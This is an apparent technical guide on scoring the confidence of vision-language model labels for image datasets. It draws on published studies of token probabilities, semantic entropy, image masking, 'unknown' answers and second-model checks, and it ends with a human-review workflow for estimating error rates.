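Entropy was higher for poor images in every model, but counting the words in the response identified poor images just as well for Qwen3.8 and better for Gemma 4. This is mainly because models often refuse to answer when they can't make out the image, and a refusal is usually longer than an answer. Gemma 4 refused on 71% of the poor images and 3% of the clear cases.

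When Wang and colleagues removed the effect of length from scores based on sampled answers, the best AUROC for poor images fell to 0.67 for Gemma 4 and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini figure is uncertain because other ways of controlling for length gave 0.66 and 0.73.

Refusals are a useful warning in labelling, but a prompt can easily suppress them. Asking four models for short answers reduced the share of refusals on poor images from 27–71% to 11–43%. A prompt that accepts only labels from a fixed list allows no refusals, so it helps to include an answer such as "image unclear" and count how often the model uses it.

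In another experiment, Wang and colleagues altered clear images and questions in 15 ways and checked whether the model's uncertainty rose. They used three scores that compare sampled answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about token probabilities. Four models faced most of the disturbances on six sets of questions, which makes 24 combinations. The table counts the combinations in which uncertainty rose more often than resampling alone would explain:

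| Disturbance | Combinations with a clear rise |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 22 of 24 |
| Coarse pixels | 21 of 24 |
| Blur | 20 of 24 |
| Inverted colours | 9 of 24 |
| Much darker or much brighter image | 8 of 24 |
| Question rewritten to ask for an opinion | 22 of 24 |
| Typing errors in the question | 9 of 24 |
| Relevant part of the image hidden | 12 of 24 |
| Question rewritten to be ambiguous | 1 of 8 |

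The scores responded to noise and blur much more reliably than to changes in brightness, which fits the result for severe low light. The last row is weak evidence, because GPT-4o wrote the ambiguous questions and nobody checked whether they were ambiguous. When the researchers edited questions so that several objects definitely fit the description, uncertainty did rise in two models.

A score that doesn't rise is harmless if the answer stays right. To find out whether the score rises when the model makes an error, the researchers altered computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes and looked for right answers that became wrong. Turning random pixels black or white changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers from right to wrong on 40.9% of questions about an object's attributes.

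The rise in a score from the clean image to the altered one detected these new errors with a median AUROC of only 0.60 across models, disturbances and scores, including scores based on token probabilities. The score on the altered image alone did better, at 0.69. It also suits a labelling team, which has no clean copy of a bad photograph.

### When the right label is not on the list

A model that must choose from a fixed list of labels can give a wrong label with high confidence if the right one is missing. Suppose a model gives "bus", "truck" and "van" probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for a photograph of a bus. If someone removes "bus" from the list and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1, "truck" rises to 0.80, almost as high as the probability the model gave the right label.

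In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions about 1,680 medical images, with 210 images from each of eight types, such as MRI scans and microscope pictures. Each question had two to five options, which the researchers shuffled up to four times. They sampled ten answers for each order and counted the most common choice as the model's answer.

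They then made two new versions of every question. The first added the option "None of the options is correct" and kept the right answer, which lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The second replaced the right answer with that option, making it the correct choice, which lowered accuracy by 12.3 to 32.7 points.

The table shows the second change for six of the models, with each uncertainty score scaled from 0 to 100. The "chosen option" score uses only the token that names the option, and the "whole answer" score averages the negative log-probability over all tokens.

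| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, right answer replaced | Change in uncertainty, chosen option | Change in uncertainty, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 42.2% | 9.5% | −1.9 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 44.1% | 17.6% | +1.9 | +9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.0% | 31.4% | +2.4 | −1.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 39.0% | 13.0% | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.0% | 30.7% | +0.6 | +1.2 |
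| Molmo 7B | 33.9% | 1.6% | −28.3 | −25.0 |

For 11 of the 12 models, the uncertainty of the chosen option changed by less than 6 points. Molmo 7B became much more certain, but this probably has little to do with the right answer being missing, because its uncertainty fell by 24 points when the researchers added the "none" option and left the right answer in place.

Ten of the 12 models picked "none" less often than random guessing would. There were at most five options, so a random guess would pick it at least 20% of the time. Adding "none of these" to a list of labels is still worthwhile because it lowers accuracy only slightly, but it won't catch most of the images that belong to no listed class. Someone has to check a sample for such images, preferably before finalizing the list.

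A model's uncertainty on the original question partly predicted whether it would answer wrongly after the question was changed. Fazla and colleagues tested this on questions that the model had first answered correctly. For the largest Qwen2.5-VL, the chosen-option score had an AUROC of 0.80 when they added "none" and 0.65 when they replaced the right answer. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 0.77 and 0.63.

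This makes sense because a model that clearly recognises the right answer is more likely to detect when it is missing. But many confident answers failed too. When the right option was removed, the largest Qwen2.5-VL failed on about 60% of the questions it had answered correctly, and the researchers consider the prediction too weak for judging individual answers. The prediction is more useful for estimating how fragile a batch of labels is.

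The scores were also usually worse at finding wrong labels on the types of image where the model was less accurate. The largest Qwen2.5-VL got 69% of the MRI questions right, and its scores were best at finding errors there. On endoscopy and tissue samples, it got 32% to 34% right, and no score had an AUROC clearly above 0.60. Across image types, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of at least 0.5 in 74 of 96 combinations of model and score.

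The study supports the advice to score only the tokens that state the label. The chosen-option score was among the best at separating right from wrong answers for 11 of the 12 models. For the largest Qwen2.5-VL model, the chosen-option score had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the average over the whole answer.

### Ambiguous images

A sharp, well-lit image can still be open to two readings. In the study by Ta and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL called a bag in one photograph a "pouch" every time it was sampled. Its answers included "bag" and "pocket" only after the researchers added slight noise to the image.

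One proposed explanation is that the model forms one interpretation of the image while processing it, before generating any text. Sampling randomizes the choice of words without changing this interpretation. If the model's internal representation of the image strongly favors "pouch", the token probabilities will be high and repeated answers will agree.

To test this, Ta and colleagues measured the model's certainty about the image. They converted the final vector of every visual token into word probabilities, as the model does when it generates text, and averaged the entropy across tokens. Low entropy means that the probability for each part of the image is concentrated on a few words.

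They then compared two groups of questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly, the 20% with the lowest visual entropy and the 20% with the highest. When the model was asked the same question repeatedly, its answers varied a lot in the high-entropy group but little in the low-entropy group, although every answer in both groups was wrong. Adding noise to the images made the answers in the low-entropy group vary more.

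The result fits the explanation but doesn't fully establish it. A model learns to produce words from the vectors at text positions, so words read from visual positions only roughly indicate which answer the model has reached. Noise increased the variety of answers in all four repeats, which covered two models and two datasets, but one of the increases could easily be chance.

The remedy, Visual Semantic Entropy, varies the image and keeps the question fixed:

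1. The model answers the question about the original image with greedy decoding. This is the answer to be scored.
2. Software makes ten copies of the image, each with slight random noise.
3. The model answers the same question once for each copy, with sampling at temperature 1.
4. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing and picks a typical answer from each group.
5. The score is the average difference in meaning between the typical answers of two randomly drawn groups, where larger groups are more likely to be drawn.

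Suppose six of the ten answers are "pouch", three are "bag" and one is "pocket", and the difference in meaning between any two of these words is 1. The score is then 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, which is the Gini impurity of the answers. The score is lower if "pouch" and "bag" are close in meaning, and zero if all ten answers are "pouch".

Ta and colleagues do not reword the question because rewording it changes the answers for reasons unrelated to the image. When they varied both the question and the image, groups of similar answers tended to come from the same wording. For Qwen2.5-VL, the most common wording accounted for 54% of the answers in an average group, while the most common version of the image accounted for 39%.

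These are the AUROCs for two models. Semantic entropy also groups sampled answers by meaning, but it uses the original image each time:

| Questions | Model | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| | Gemma 3 | 0.530 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| VILP | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| | Gemma 3 | 0.528 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
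| VLMs Are Biased | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.537 | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| | Gemma 3 | 0.694 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

The method beat mean token entropy every time, often by a wide margin, but the noise explains only part of the gain. The researchers also ran their grouping method on A-OKVQA without noise. Adding the noise raised the AUROC by 0.07 for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.03 for Gemma 3 and 0.04 for Qwen3-VL. For Qwen3-VL, the AUROC was 0.58 with plain token entropy and 0.76 with the grouping method without noise, so most of the gain for that model came from comparing whole answers.

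Noise might make a model unstable without revealing any ambiguity. To check this, the researchers added noise to only part of the image. Noise on the objects mentioned in the question or answer gave an AUROC of 0.791, and noise on the rest of the image gave 0.752. Both work, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on the relevant objects, but noise on those objects is somewhat more informative.

Generating ten extra answers per image may be too expensive for a large collection. A team could use the method only for labels that are easy to confuse, such as "pouch" and "bag", even when their token probabilities are high. The method is still weak on the hardest questions, such as those in VILP, where neither model's AUROC exceeded 0.67.

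### Answers that follow habit

Ta and colleagues describe VILP and VLMs Are Biased, a set of misleading images, as tests of ambiguity, but both sets also exploit expectations. As in the earlier blue orange example, a model can give the usual answer with high confidence, and the token probability doesn't show whether that answer came from the image.

Models can also favour a particular answer out of habit, whatever the question. In *Verb Mirage*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models whether someone in a photograph was performing a certain action, for example whether a person holding a cup was washing it. The models tended to say "yes". LLaVA-1.5 recognised 97% of the actions that were present, but only 41% of its "yes" answers were correct. Together with its accuracy of 52%, these figures imply that it wrongly said "yes" to about 71% of the questions about absent actions. For Qwen2-VL-7B,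 the same calculation gives about 34%.

The errors also depended on how common the verb was. Models often accepted common actions, such as holding or riding, that were absent from the image, and rejected rare ones that were present. These models are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models, but the bias is still worth testing for when labeling images with yes-or-no questions.

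LLaVA-1.5 usually gave its "yes" answers higher probabilities than its "no" answers. A single review threshold would therefore send reviewers mostly "no" answers, although the model's main fault was saying "yes" too often. The probabilities were still useful, because within each type of answer, wrong answers mostly had lower probabilities than right ones.

Wang and colleagues also ranked images by the probability of "yes" for each action. The ranking had a mean average precision of 68.4. A score of 100 would mean that every image that shows the action ranked above every image that doesn't. A CLIP model trained on the same dataset reached 60.5.

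This kind of bias is much easier to correct than errors whose scores overlap with those of right answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 when an action is present and 0.70 when it is absent. The model always answers "yes", but a cut-off of 0.85 separates the two cases. Checked answers can show where to set the cut-off, and separate cut-offs for common and rare categories may help further. However, no cut-off can catch the error with the blue orange if the model gives the answer "orange" the same probability as it does for an ordinary one.

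In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to state two confidence levels so they could learn where confident errors come from. One level is for what the model reports seeing in the image, and the other is for the reasoning that follows. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, so a low value for either keeps it low. For example, 0.1 for the image and 1.0 for the reasoning give an overall confidence of 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.55.

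The researchers reviewed 1,000 answers by hand and sorted the wrong ones with an overall confidence above 0.40 into three groups:

- **Visual hallucination**, the largest group, where the model reported something that was not in the image or misread what was there.
- **Reasoning bias**, where the model took a faulty logical shortcut.
- **Shortcut reliance**, where the model followed its expectations instead of the evidence in the image.

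The first and third groups overlap somewhat, because expectations can also lead a model to report something that isn't there. Most of the questions involved mathematics or diagrams, so the proportions may differ for ordinary photographs. The cut-off of 0.40 is also low for calling an error confident. Even so, the result suggests that reviewers of high-scoring labels should look at the image before reading the model's explanation.

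In a second test, Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B only the text of mathematics questions that depend on a picture. Before their training, the model's average stated confidence was 0.70 without the pictures and 0.93 with them. After their training, it was 0.22 without them and 0.83 with them. A model can therefore state substantial confidence without any visual evidence, although token probabilities may behave differently.

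Asking for two confidence levels did not help by itself. An earlier training method with a single level had an average AUROC of 0.694 over 13 sets of questions, and splitting it in two gave 0.682. The AUROC rose to 0.751 only when the researchers also rewarded the model for matching its visual confidence to a signal computed from its token probabilities:

visual certainty = log(effect of masking the image) − log(mean token entropy)

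The software hides 80% of the image and measures how much the token probabilities change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose two descriptions both have a mean entropy of 0.1. If masking changes the probabilities by 2.0 for the first and 0.05 for the second, their visual certainty is 3.0 and −0.7. Entropy alone can't distinguish them, even though the second description hardly depends on the image.

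The signal can also be used without training. On 1,500 image descriptions by Qwen3-VL-4B, it separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. This is more encouraging than Hoche and colleagues' finding that weighting tokens by the effect of removing the image barely improved on plain entropy. The two studies used different models and tasks, and long descriptions contain more words that a model can guess without the image. The signal needs a separate test on labels because a label of one or two words has fewer tokens to measure.

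## Other checks to use with token probabilities

Some providers don't return token probabilities, and in other cases the score is too weak to find most of the wrong labels. Several other checks can help, though each misses some confident errors and some need far more resources than others.

### What providers return

This is the position for the main providers as of December 2026, as far as their documentation and forums show:

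| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently, with reasoning turned off |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Yes, with reasoning turned off |
| Gemini 3 models | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |
| Claude models | Not in studies from 2024 and 2025 |
| Models that a team runs itself | Yes, for the whole vocabulary |

OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an API option that lists each token with its log-probability and the most probable alternatives. But *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove this option unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2. *Using GPT-5.4* has the same rule for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which don't reason by default.

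AI SDK, a third-party programming toolkit, removes the option to request token probabilities for every GPT-6 model, according to its *OpenAI* page. In the forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels reported getting an empty list whenever the request enforced a fixed output format. Sending one test request with the exact settings can reveal such problems before they affect the labelling of a whole collection.

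*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post by J_Kvt on Google's developer forum, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. A reply, apparently from Google, said this is intended for all 3.X models but didn't mention Gemini 4. The evidence for Claude is older. A 2024 medical study excluded Claude because Anthropic's interface gave no log-probabilities, and Azad and colleagues had to ask Claude Haiku 4.5 to state likelihoods instead.

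Having to turn reasoning off does little harm when the model is naming what is in a photograph, because the label's probability is usually more informative without reasoning.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Verbalized confidence is the check that takes the least extra computation. The prompt asks for the label and a confidence level from 0 to 100, which adds a few tokens per image and works with any provider. The confidence level separates right from wrong answers poorly, although in principle it applies to the label and not its wording, so it shouldn't fall just because "sofa" and "couch" compete for probability.

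Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared it with token probability for nine language models. The 2,522 multiple-choice questions came from US medical licensing exams and were text only, so the study is indirect evidence about images. Each model gave a letter and a confidence level, and the researchers recorded the probability of the letter. These are the AUROCs for five of the models:

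| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Token probability did better than stated confidence in all nine comparisons. The stated confidence levels were mostly multiples of 5 above 80, so right and wrong answers often had the same score.

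With the best cut-off for GPT-4o's token probability, people would check about 28% of the answers and find 87% of the errors, compared with checking about 38% and finding 74% with the best cut-off for its stated confidence. The researchers chose both cut-offs on the same answers they tested, so both results are probably a little too good. The token-probability cut-off rounds to 100%, so software should save the full log-probability rather than a rounded percentage.

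*VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with perplexity on four models and four sets of questions about images. Perplexity had the higher AUROC in 14 of the 16 combinations. Stated confidence is therefore mainly a fallback for closed models. It may occasionally catch errors that token probability misses, since it did slightly better on Ferdous's very dark food photographs, but neither score worked well there.

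A related check is to show the model the image and its proposed label in a new conversation, ask "Is this label correct?" and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 0.72 and "no" has 0.18, the score is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18), or 0.80. This takes one more run per image but only one output token. It can avoid the problem of competing names, because the question is about a single label. However, it still needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with closed models that don't provide them.

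Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested an elaborate version of this check on text questions, first showing the model some alternative answers and a few worked examples. Its AUROC averaged 0.698 over 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for an entropy score based on the token probabilities of sampled answers. That gain hardly justifies running the model again, although the check seemed to improve with model size.

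### Comparing repeated answers

Answer agreement doesn't need token probabilities. If the software asks the model the same question ten times with sampling turned on and seven of the answers are "raccoon", the agreement is 0.7. Ten samples produce about ten times as much output as one, and may need ten times as much image processing if the provider doesn't reuse the processing from the first request.

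Agreement between sampled answers is most useful when the model reasons before it answers, but some providers limit control over sampling. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom temperatures, according to Google Cloud's release notes, so a team can't raise the temperature to get more varied answers.

Exact matching counts "sofa" and "couch" as disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning:

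1. The model answers the question about ten times, with sampling.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. Without token probabilities, it uses each group's share of the samples.
4. The score is the entropy over the groups, and a higher value means less confidence.

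Suppose the ten answers are "sofa" four times, "couch" three times, "settee" twice and "bed" once. Agreement is 0.4, and the entropy over the four words is 1.28 nats. When "sofa", "couch" and "settee" are grouped as one meaning, that meaning has 0.9 of the answers, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

In the text-only tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, about 0.10 higher than entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. A version that counts sampled answers instead of using token probabilities did about as well. But the answers were whole sentences, which vary far more in wording than labels do. If a prompt allows only one name per category, grouping adds nothing to a simple count.

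The results on images depend on the model. In tests by Park and colleagues, semantic entropy beat perplexity in all 12 combinations with LLaVA-1.5 or InternVL3.5. It did worse than perplexity in all four with Qwen2.5-VL, where semantic entropy's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.60. This may be because Qwen2.5-VL repeats the same answer even when it is wrong, as it did with the "pouch".

Grouping also requires deciding whether answers that differ only in detail count as the same. "Beagle" implies "dog", but not the reverse, so the procedure treats them as different answers. Farquhar and colleagues had the same problem when some answers gave a full date and others only the year.

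### Five samples with the same wrong label

Suppose a collection includes a photograph of a raccoon dog, a wild relative of foxes with a raccoon's dark mask. The model gives "raccoon" a probability of 0.97, the same as it gives for a real raccoon. The team samples five answers for each photograph:

| | Raccoon | Raccoon dog |
|---|---|---|
| Five sampled answers | raccoon, five times | raccoon, five times |
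| Answer agreement | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0 |
| Token probability | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Label | right | wrong |

The repeated answers don't distinguish the two photographs, and more samples would only give a better estimate of the 0.97. Farquhar and colleagues' method targets wrong answers that change from one sample to the next, and they say it doesn't help with consistent errors.

Finding this error requires new information, such as an altered image, another model or a person who knows the animal.

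### Measuring how much the image reduces uncertainty

VAUQ, the method that Park and colleagues propose, looks for confidence that doesn't come from the image. It covers the part of the image that the model relied on most and checks whether the model becomes less certain:

1. The model answers the question, and the software computes the mean token entropy, H.
2. The software adds up the attention that the answer's tokens paid to each part of the image, using the middle and later layers of the network.
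3. It hides the parts with the most attention. In one example with LLaVA-1.5, it hid 60% of the image.
4. It runs the model again on the same answer with the partly hidden image and computes the new mean entropy, H(masked).
5. The score is H − α × (H(masked) − H), where a higher score means that the answer is more likely to be wrong. The weight α worked best between about 0.5 and 1.5.

Suppose α = 1 and a model gives "orange" as the color of a blue orange, with an entropy of 0.10 nats. Hiding the fruit raises the entropy only to 0.15, so the VAUQ score is 0.05. The same model labels a photograph "bus", also with an entropy of 0.10, but hiding the bus raises the entropy to 1.20, so the score is −1.00. The two answers have the same entropy, but VAUQ rates "orange" as riskier.

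VILP suits this idea because it pairs the same question with an image that fits expectations and one that contradicts them. These are the AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL:

| Score | LLaVA, expected | LLaVA, unexpected | Qwen, expected | Qwen, unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.832 | 0.484 | 0.684 | 0.445 |
| Effect of masking alone | 0.609 | 0.752 | 0.565 | 0.630 |
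| VAUQ | 0.836 | 0.704 | 0.681 | 0.601 |

On the unexpected images, entropy ranked the answers slightly worse than chance. VAUQ ranked them much better, and masking alone did better still. On the ordinary images, VAUQ did almost as well as entropy.

Across all four models and four question sets, the averages were as follows. The times are for VILP:

| Score | Mean AUROC | Seconds per answer, LLaVA | Seconds per answer, Qwen |
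|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.82 |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | not reported | not reported |
| Semantic entropy | 0.67 | 7.05 | 12.4 |
| VAUQ | 0.74 | 0.73 | 2.16 |

This is a large gain for little extra time. Hoche and colleagues got only small gains from removing the image, probably because they use only each token's share of the image's effect, so an answer that barely depends on the image gets the same total weight as one that depends on it heavily. VAUQ keeps the size of the effect, so it can also change the ranking of one-word labels.

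The choice of which part of the image to hide matters less. On a set of questions with the relevant region marked, LLaVA's AUROC was 0.786 when the software hid that region, 0.778 when it hid the parts with the most attention, and 0.752 when it used a blank image.

VAUQ needs access to the model's attention, so it only works for models that a team runs itself. The team also needs some checked answers to choose α and the share of the image to hide. Settings chosen on one question set gave an AUROC of 0.723 on another, close to the 0.732 from settings chosen on the second set itself. VAUQ probably wouldn't catch the raccoon dog error, because the model did use the image but misread it, so hiding the animal would raise the entropy a lot.

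### Letting the model answer "unknown"

Models rarely decline to label an image unless the prompt invites them to. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on 1,404 pairs of videos, in which one change makes the outcome of a physical event impossible to tell. The best model got only 0.292 on a score that rewards both correct answers and justified abstention. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could tell answerable from unanswerable cases with an AUROC of up to 0.91. The vectors therefore contained much of the information needed to abstain, but the models didn't use it in their answers.

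In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) told models to answer "unknown" when they could not confidently classify an image. This instruction adds only one line to the prompt and needs no probabilities. It can catch images that are unclear or belong to no listed class, which token averages often miss.

They used 3,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 1,800 belonged to one of ten listed classes and 1,200 did not. In a second test, the models sorted images of heart signals (ECGs) into normal and abnormal, with 500 random line drawings mixed in among 1,000 real ECGs. The table shows how often each model answered "unknown", calculated from the published precision and recall:

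| Model | Photos outside the classes | Photos inside the classes | Random lines | Real ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72% | 0.4% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 97% | 1% | 97% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 99% | 2% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 2% | 100% | 89% |

The prompt worked very well on ordinary photographs, at least for the newer models. But on ECGs, the largest Qwen and GPT-4o-mini rejected most of the valid images. Fazla and colleagues found the opposite problem on medical images, where models picked "none" too rarely. A team should therefore count the "unknown" answers on images it knows are good as well as on bad ones.

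Letting models abstain by answering "unknown" also barely helped when Wang and Nalisnick had them sort 5,000 galaxy images by shape. The set included images on which human volunteers disagreed, and accuracy fell as the disagreement rose.

They propose a test that can warn of such failures without any labels. The model samples 20 captions for an image, and a second network turns each caption into a vector. Caption diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of captions. On photographs, diversity rose as they added noise, and it was higher for the images that the models rejected. On galaxies, diversity did not change with how much people disagreed.

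Generating 20 captions per image would take a lot of compute for a whole collection, but a team can run the test on a few dozen clear images and a few dozen that people find hard. If the captions are no more diverse for the hard images, an "unknown" option will probably not help much. Like all repeated sampling, the test misses consistent errors, since a model that always mistakes the animal in an image for a raccoon will describe a raccoon in all 20 captions.

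### Asking a second model

A second model can catch the first model's consistent errors if it doesn't make the same ones. The simplest procedure is to have it label each image without seeing the first model's answer, then send disagreements to people. Asking it whether the first model's label is correct requires less output, but seeing that label may influence its answer. Either check costs roughly as much as labelling the collection again, or less if the team only checks labels that are easy to confuse.

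Suppose two models each mislabel 100 of 1,000 images. They give the same wrong label on 40 images, and their other errors fall on different images, so they disagree on 120. Checking those 120 images finds 60 of the first model's errors, including some with high token probabilities, but misses the 40 shared errors. A second model from another family, trained on different data, is more likely to share few errors with the first.

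Several judge models can do better than one. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) had five models mark unsupported text in other models' answers about images. Four of the judges had been trained on answers that people had marked, and the fifth saw six examples in its prompt. The researchers kept the text that at least two judges marked. The correlation with the marks of three people was 0.46 in English and 0.54 in Italian, a modest gain over the best single judge (0.43 and 0.50) for five times the computation.

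The number of judges who mark a piece of text helps predict whether people will mark it too. When all five judges marked a piece of text, an average of 2.1 of the three people had also marked it, compared with 0.1 when no judge had. But most of the text had no marks from judges, so it still contained about 45% of all the human marks. Some of those marks are debatable, since people often disagreed with one another, but approval from every judge still doesn't show that a label is right.

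### A workflow

Take a collection of 10,000 photographs and a model that returns token probabilities for direct answers:

1. **Check the images first.** Measure brightness, sharpness and size before labelling, and send images that fail to people. Suppose 500 fail.
2. **Label the rest.** Ask for one label and allow "unknown". Save the log-probability of every token in the label.
3. **Review the low scores.** Use the threshold chosen on checked labels, and include every "unknown". Suppose this sends 1,500 more images to people.
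4. **Add one other check where it is needed.** If reviewers keep finding the same confusion, run a second model on every image with either label. If the provider returns no probabilities, answer agreement or a second model has to do the work of step 3.
5. **Check a random share of the labels that passed.** Draw them from all 8,000, and have people label them without seeing the score or the model's answer.

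Only the last step estimates how many confident labels are wrong. Suppose people check 300 of the 8,000 labels and find 6 errors. The estimated error rate is 6/300, or 2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. That is about 160 errors among the 8,000 labels, though the true number could plausibly be from about 70 to 340. If reviewers corrected every error in the other 2,000 images, the estimated error rate for the whole collection is about 1.6%.

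Checking four times as many labels roughly halves the width of the interval. With 24 errors in 1,200 labels, the estimate is still 2%, but the interval runs from 1.3% to 3.0%. If a check of 300 labels finds no errors, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%.

It also helps to read the six errors one by one. If four of them are raccoon dogs labelled "raccoon", people can check every "raccoon" label in the collection, whatever its score. After correcting those labels, the team needs a new random sample to estimate the remaining error rate.
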